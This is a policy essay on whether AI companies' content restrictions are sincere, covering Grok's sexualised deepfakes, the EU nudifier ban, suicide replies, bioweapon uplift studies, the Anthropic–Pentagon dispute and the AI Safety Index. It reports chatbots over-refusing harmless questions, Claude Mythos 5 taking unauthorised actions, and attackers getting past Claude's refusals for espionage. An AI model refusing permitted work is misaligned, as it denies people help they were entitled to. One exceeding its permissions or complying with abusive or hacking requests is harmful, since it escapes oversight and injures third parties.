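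The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. At the end of the month, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything.

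OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the identical or nearly identical prompts that the reporters gave them. This is the best evidence that xAI could have imposed the same restriction, since its competitors had done so with similar technology. The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the comparison covers only the milder kind of abuse.

#### Why this was not a clean experiment

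X introduced the paywall and the block within a week of each other, and other events around that time may also have affected what users did. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and Musk warned the next day that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. On January 12, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Some users may have stopped because they were frightened or had lost interest.

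The figures also cover only what Grok posted publicly. A man who could no longer get a bikini picture on X might have opened the Grok app and made something worse, and researchers counting posts on X would have recorded an improvement. A proper test would have required X to block the requests for a random half of its users and find out what both halves did elsewhere, but nobody could ethically run that test with pictures of real women.

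The start of the episode is better evidence about substitutes than its end. Websites that undress people in photographs existed long before December 2025, but Grok's feature seems to have done more than move their users to a new place. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that the scale and public nature of the images on X were unique. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual images, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough, because videos take more work than pictures and are usually far more explicit. But it suggests that a refusal would stop many of the people who used Grok this way, because they would not have gone looking for a specialist site.

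Publishing the pictures on X did further harm. Grok's pictures appeared on a network with hundreds of millions of users, often in reply to a post by the woman depicted, whereas a faked picture on someone's laptop may never reach her.

### The people who do go elsewhere

Committed users behave differently. MrDeepfakes closed in 2025, about a week after the US Congress passed a law against sharing intimate images without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked three other websites for a year, and each had more posts and contributors in that time than MrDeepfakes had in its seven years. One became busier in March, before the closure, which suggests that users were following the news and moving early. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

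These were communities of people who swap and commission fakes, and closing a forum differs from refusing a request. Better and cheaper image generators may also have caused part of the overall growth. Even so, a refusal from ChatGPT seems unlikely to stop many of their members.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier for people who want restricted content to do without the big companies. A company can change how its own chatbot responds overnight, but it can't withdraw files that people have already downloaded. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that when CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, banned add-ons that reproduce a real person's likeness, people had already saved copies and could pass them on privately or upload them elsewhere.

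Substitutes therefore weaken the case for restrictions on this kind of harm but do not defeat it. A refusal by a popular chatbot probably stops many people who act on impulse, but few who cause such harm regularly.

### The European ban

In July 2026 the European Union prohibited AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems that companies offer for this purpose. It also covers general systems if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. The measures it lists include refusal training, filters, limits on use and ways of detecting abuse.

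The EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps turns a voluntary content restriction into a legal duty. Companies must keep up with the best available methods and show that their measures prevent such images or make them sufficiently less likely. A line in a usage policy wouldn't meet that standard. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

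The ban would still have missed much of what Grok did in January. It covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. It would not normally cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini, although other laws might. AI Forensics had argued for a wider definition because a picture can violate someone without being explicit, for example by removing a Muslim woman's hijab. The EU wanted to allow harmless uses such as virtual fitting rooms, and a ban on all revealing pictures would have been much harder to apply.

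On the day the EU's ban on AI "nudifiers" took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still available in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. He and his co-author tested the sites with a realistic picture of a woman who didn't exist. None of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Most appeared to rely on users ticking a box to say they had consent.

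The test couldn't show that the sites would break the law with a real photograph, because it didn't involve a real person who could withhold consent. Mantzarlis argues that regulators will need either to see how the sites process pictures or to have a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by volunteers. At least two of the sites said they used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

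*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The Austrian politician Lena Schilling, who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' operators had known since July that the ban was coming.

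Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, had already warned that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found results linking 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. Many results were old search entries or pages advertising a nudifier beside a politician's portrait. Eight members, all women, appeared in faked images that were still online. The researchers want payment companies, app stores and web hosts to share responsibility. The Commission has started on part of this by asking Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep nudifiers off their services.

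In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

### Self-harm

People who ask a chatbot about suicide are often in danger themselves. Besides withholding information, the chatbot has to respond with care and help them reach someone who can support them. A refusal that simply ends the conversation may leave them more alone.

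Research on suicide prevention suggests that even an imperfect obstacle can help. *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) combined studies of physical barriers at places where people had often died by suicide. Deaths at those places fell steeply, and although they rose somewhat at similar places nearby, there were still fewer deaths overall. Many people did not look for a substitute, perhaps because a crisis can pass. A chatbot's reply is a much weaker obstacle than a barrier, so we can't assume its effect would be as large.

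Chatbots handle the clearest cases better than the ambiguous ones. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide for *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, and 13 clinicians sorted them into five levels of risk. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, because a chatbot may answer a question one time and decline the next.

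ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions and never directly answered the very high-risk ones. At the second-highest risk level, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. But Gemini also often declined to give even basic statistics that a student or a worried parent might need. The researchers recorded whether the chatbots answered, not whether the answers were dangerous. They also asked each question in a single message, whereas the lawsuits against OpenAI describe weeks of conversation.

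OpenAI has data on real conversations that outside researchers lack. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. With that many people affected, a small improvement in the replies could matter a great deal.

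OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% with the previous version. It reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations, which it chose because models were likely to fail in them. Long conversations were the right thing to test because OpenAI had admitted two months earlier that safeguards could weaken as conversations grew longer.

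OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and did the scoring. The figures also don't measure how many people suffered less harm, which would require knowing what happened to users after they closed the app. A trial that gave some people in crisis a worse chatbot would be indefensible, so the case for these restrictions will probably continue to depend on clinicians' judgement of the replies.

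### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Harm from biological weapons would be very rare but could be enormous, so the estimated benefit of a restriction depends heavily on the assumed chance of an outbreak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year seek serious help with a pathogen. A company refuses 90% of them, half of those cannot get the help elsewhere, and the help would have given each a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak that kills a million people. The restriction saves 4,500 lives a year on average. If the chance is one in 100,000 instead, it saves 45. No one knows which chance is closer to the truth, because there are too few cases to count.

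Researchers therefore measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than without it. Anthropic ran such a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, according to Anthropic's system card. Each group had at most about ten people, so the estimate was imprecise. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help and released the model with stricter safeguards.

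Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 beginners in a real laboratory, on tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Among participants who could use AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from no benefit to more than double the success rate.

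The laboratory trial is the stronger evidence about amateurs, and it gives some support to the view that the danger was exaggerated in 2025. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists, who could act on advice that a beginner can't use. It also tested models that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. Anthropic restricted Fable 5 so heavily in June 2026 because it was concerned that the model might provide help that a malicious user couldn't find anywhere else.

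If Anthropic is right about that, hardly any refused users would have a substitute at first, so a restriction would do the most good in the months after a model's release. Its value would fall as other companies caught up, especially once someone published an open-weight model with the same abilities. A few months can still be useful if governments and laboratories spend them improving vaccines, screening orders for genetic material or watching for outbreaks. There is thus a better argument for restricting a company's strongest model than for permanently restricting an old one.

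At least one real case of hacking with AI is well documented. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them, and Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work.

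The attackers got past Claude's refusals, which shows that a skilled and patient group can defeat such safeguards. Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets. In this case monitoring, which is less visible than refusals, did more good, although nobody can count the less skilled attackers who gave up when Claude refused them. Anthropic was reporting on its own product and had reasons to publicise an attack that it stopped.

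Restrictions on hacking have an unusual drawback, because the people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as the people who attack them. A refusal that delays an attacker can also delay the engineer trying to fix the flaw. OpenAI responds to this problem by refusing more requests from accounts it considers risky. This can stop more attackers without stopping more engineers if OpenAI judges the accounts well, but if it misjudges them, a student with a new account may be refused help that an experienced criminal still gets.

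### Harmless questions and safer answers

Early chatbots often refused requests merely because of the words in them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, meaning stop a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally recommended, fully refused 38% of them, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6%. The questions were deliberately awkward, so these aren't the rates ordinary users experienced, and both models are now old. But the gap between the models suggests that much of the over-refusal was avoidable.

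Content restrictions hurt some users more than others. Medical questions mention drugs, overdoses and diseases, and the early filter on Fable 5 blocked people asking about their own symptoms. Questions about a minority can contain the same words as abuse of that minority. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, gave Llama 2 harmless prompts about different groups of people and found that its safeguards reduced its helpfulness more for some groups than for others. People in those groups get a worse product because the company is trying to protect them from insults.

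In education, it can be hard to tell an over-refusal from good teaching. El Touny collected a few examples in an online survey. Gemini declined to complete a student's assignment but offered to explain the task, improve the writing and suggest references, which El Touny considered reasonable. ChatGPT cited safety when it refused a question about a technical measure in the US government's AI Action Plan, then answered when the user rephrased it. That refusal protected nobody, because the plan is public.

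Any assessment of content restrictions should include the damage done by refusing harmless questions, but that damage is hard to compare with the harms the restrictions are meant to prevent. Companies can count these refusals fairly easily, but not how many patients gave up and didn't see a doctor, or how many students decided that a subject must be shameful.

OpenAI adopted safe-completion partly to reduce over-refusal. When someone asks about fireworks, the model can explain the general principles and leave out the dangerous details, without having to infer the person's intent. Harmless users still get most of what they want, while malicious users don't get everything they need. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe.

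Partial answers make the share of requests refused an even poorer measure of safety. A researcher who counts refusals would record the fireworks reply as a failure or a success depending on whether he looked for a flat no or only for an apology. To measure safety, he would have to judge how much the reply helps someone who wants to do harm, which takes expert knowledge.

Partial answers also work only when the danger is in the details. That is often the case in chemistry or computer code, where general knowledge is of limited use without the exact steps, but not with a sexualised picture of a real person. Grok gave a partial answer when it stopped making bikini pictures and produced leotards instead, but the woman in the picture still hadn't agreed to it.

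## Do companies keep their restrictions when keeping them is costly?

The complaint's fourth claim is that companies intend their content restrictions to draw attention away from other problems. Few internal documents about that intent have become public, but outsiders can see what a company does when a restriction starts to lose it money or customers.

Economists call an action a costly signal when it is too expensive for someone who only wants to look committed. Suppose a restriction earns a company $50 million worth of goodwill. One company cares about nothing else. Another also cares about the harm that the restriction prevents, and would pay a further $200 million to prevent it. What they do depends on the cost:

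- At $20 million, both companies keep the restriction.
- At $150 million, only the company that cares about the harm keeps it.
- At $400 million, both companies drop it.

Outsiders can learn about motive only from the $150 million case. Many content restrictions probably cost much less than they earn, since a company loses few customers by refusing to help with a nerve agent. A company that drops a restriction when keeping it would cost $400 million may still have cared about the harm, but not enough to give up that much money.

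Keeping an expensive restriction doesn't prove that a company is sincere either, because outsiders don't know how much the resulting goodwill is worth. If a reputation for safety brings in $300 million over ten years, a company that spends $150 million on it still makes a profit. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes such returns in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A company could do all this out of concern, for long-term profit or for both reasons.

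### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far, because the government said in advance what the company would lose by keeping its restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for military customers was already looser than its public one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

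On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

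Anthropic stood to lose much more than the value of the contract. It gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and the Pentagon said in a memo that the company was using the negotiations for public relations. But a company that only wanted good publicity could have defended the two limits until the deadline and then accepted a vague compromise. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival, accused OpenAI of roughly that kind of compromise and called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

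The two limits were expensive to keep but may not have prevented much harm. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. They also left most military work unrestricted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes an interview in which Amodei was asked about a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a human made the final decision.

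Two courts have since ruled differently, under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

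On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by mid-November the court had not announced whether it would. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

The judges ruled on the government's conduct, not on why Anthropic kept its limits, but their decisions affect what the next company risks by keeping similar ones. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

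In hindsight, Anthropic could afford the dispute. On November 19 it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its managers couldn't have counted on that in February, and their decision is evidence of their motives only in light of what they expected at the time.

The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic cared about those two limits for more than short-term publicity, but much weaker evidence about its other restrictions. When the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the government to get the agency the access it needed. That was probably sensible, but it shows that Anthropic adjusts its restrictions for customers it trusts.

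### Models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Mythos to selected partners, who used it to find and repair security flaws. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, sometimes for under $50 a run. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public during the restriction.

Anthropic also gained access to the White House. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei and senior officials there discussed working together on Mythos, although the government had blacklisted the company only weeks earlier. Government pressure also makes it harder to tell whether a company's restraint is voluntary. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

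Later in the summer Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. OpenAI took similar measures. A company concerned only with its image would also have needed to respond to incidents like these, but Anthropic put some of the effort into privacy, which critics say AI companies neglect.

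On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up.

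Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time to pause pretraining when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

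Lifland was more hopeful about another of Amodei's promises, that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that if the company kept doing this, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

The estimate of two to three days doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere, because a delay can cost a company a lot and still change little for everyone else. Investors' reaction is better evidence of motive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, which suggests that the delay may not have been a financial sacrifice. Nolan also noted growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, so the company had a reputation to repair. But moving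 100 engineers is costly, and Anthropic, which had gone public 11 days earlier, couldn't be sure how investors would respond.

### Weakened pledges and opposition to laws

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised in some form to pause development if their models came too close to specified dangers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that all four had weakened or abandoned these promises. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

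A promise to pause is easy to make while the danger is years away, and harder to keep as the models improve. A company that made the promise for its image would abandon it at about this point, but a sincere company might too if it feared falling behind a more careless rival. Companies can also reasonably argue for flexibility, because AI changes quickly and an old commitment can tie them to measures that no longer help. However, the companies made the promise easier to escape instead of keeping it firm and improving its terms, and that is hard to explain as an improvement in safety.

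Anthropic and OpenAI still talk about slowing down. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI said democratic governments should ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' support for a pause depends on many well-funded competitors, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify, so no company has to stop first. Anthropic's November delay went further because it didn't depend on other companies, but Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time.

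The same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. The reversals show that companies can drop a published ban when a large customer becomes available, though these companies may have changed their minds about national defence, and some people consider military work responsible. Anthropic's two remaining limits look more like exceptions to a policy of accepting military money than signs of a general resistance to it.

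Lobbying is another test, because a company that already takes a precaution should lose little if the law requires it. The institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California AI safety law, and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. They also criticised its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising committee. They called Google largely uncooperative on policy and regarded Anthropic's involvement as generally positive.

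These judgements come from people who want stricter laws. A company can sincerely object to a badly drafted bill, and a large company can support regulation partly because smaller competitors would find it harder to comply. Even so, OpenAI's record on legislation fits poorly with its statements that governments should decide.

### OpenAI's looser content rules

OpenAI has also relaxed some of the refusals that people notice most. In March 2025 it began letting ChatGPT make pictures of public figures, lifting the kind of block that Yitz had mocked in 2022. That October, Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health and now had better tools for dealing with that risk.

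OpenAI missed the December date for its erotic chatbot, then postponed it again. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI has, however, loosened its rules on some sensitive material.

Less than two months after the Raine family sued OpenAI, Altman announced that its chatbot would soon write erotica. A company that relied on refusals for its reputation would hesitate to do this, especially when it had good reason to look cautious. Altman evidently expected the change to please more users than it offended, which fits the finding by Zheng and colleagues that users dislike being refused. The announcement makes it hard to believe that OpenAI values every refusal as a way to protect its reputation.

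A narrower version of the theory could still be true. A company might relax the restrictions that annoy its customers and keep the ones that impress legislators, such as those on biological weapons. A company that cared mainly about harm would relax the restrictions that prevent the least harm. Either policy could lead a company to allow erotica for adults first, so we can't tell from the plan which one OpenAI was following. A better test would be a restriction that prevents serious harm but that users hardly notice, or one that the public admires even though it does little good.

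OpenAI may have shelved the plan because it worried about users' wellbeing, its reputation, or the effort the feature would take away from other products, so that decision doesn't settle the question either.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a wider comparison of companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public evidence up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

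| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
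| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers concluded that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements about safety that did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation. They drew the sharpest contrast between Hassabis's public statements and Google's political actions. One reviewer also accused companies of "safety-washing", arguing that they sell their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

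Some of the detailed findings look consistent with the costly-signal argument. Five companies have published safety frameworks, which is relatively easy. Almost none has its safety tests reviewed by anyone truly independent, which would be harder and might produce embarrassing results. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

The institute campaigns for regulation and worries most about extreme, large-scale risks. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the index's previous edition, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies face less regulation than restaurants. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns.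 Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own safeguards.

Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering the survey and the other for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence, where the statement is one of the institute's own projects. With so many indicators, this probably has little effect on the overall ranking, but a company could lose marks simply for disagreeing with the institute.

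The index also can't show whether companies neglect the issues in the complaint. It has one indicator for user privacy, none for energy or water, and none specifically for sycophancy or emotional dependence, although the reviewers did consider lawsuits over self-harm. The institute acknowledges that its grades don't fully capture some harms, including environmental costs and the erosion of users' independent thinking.

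### Which companies does the complaint fit?

Anthropic is the hardest company to accuse of bad faith, because it accepted an expensive punishment to keep two restrictions. But in 2025 it had dropped its promise not to train on users' chats unless they opted in, so it doesn't protect every commitment equally. Its restraint has cost it the most on weapons, surveillance and the dangers of advanced models, the subjects it is best known for. A company can sincerely care about those risks and still neglect others.

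The accusation that AI companies care mainly about their image fits OpenAI better. It weakened its conditions for pausing, opposed a safety law and stopped treating persuasion as a severe risk. But it has also been willing to loosen refusals, which suggests that it wants to attract users at least as much as it wants to look strict. Commercial pressure explains these decisions better than a plan to use refusals to distract from its electricity use.

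Google can be accused of lobbying in ways that don't match its public statements about safety. It is harder to accuse Google of neglect, since it has studied manipulation in detail and publishes more about energy than most of its competitors.

The complaint that companies use content restrictions to look responsible hardly applies to xAI, which had barely imposed any and let Grok publicly generate images undressing women until regulators and the press objected. DeepSeek and Mistral have not published safety frameworks, so they also have little that would make them look responsible. Mistral, which came last in the index, published environmental figures in the summer of 2025, while Anthropic, which came first, did not.
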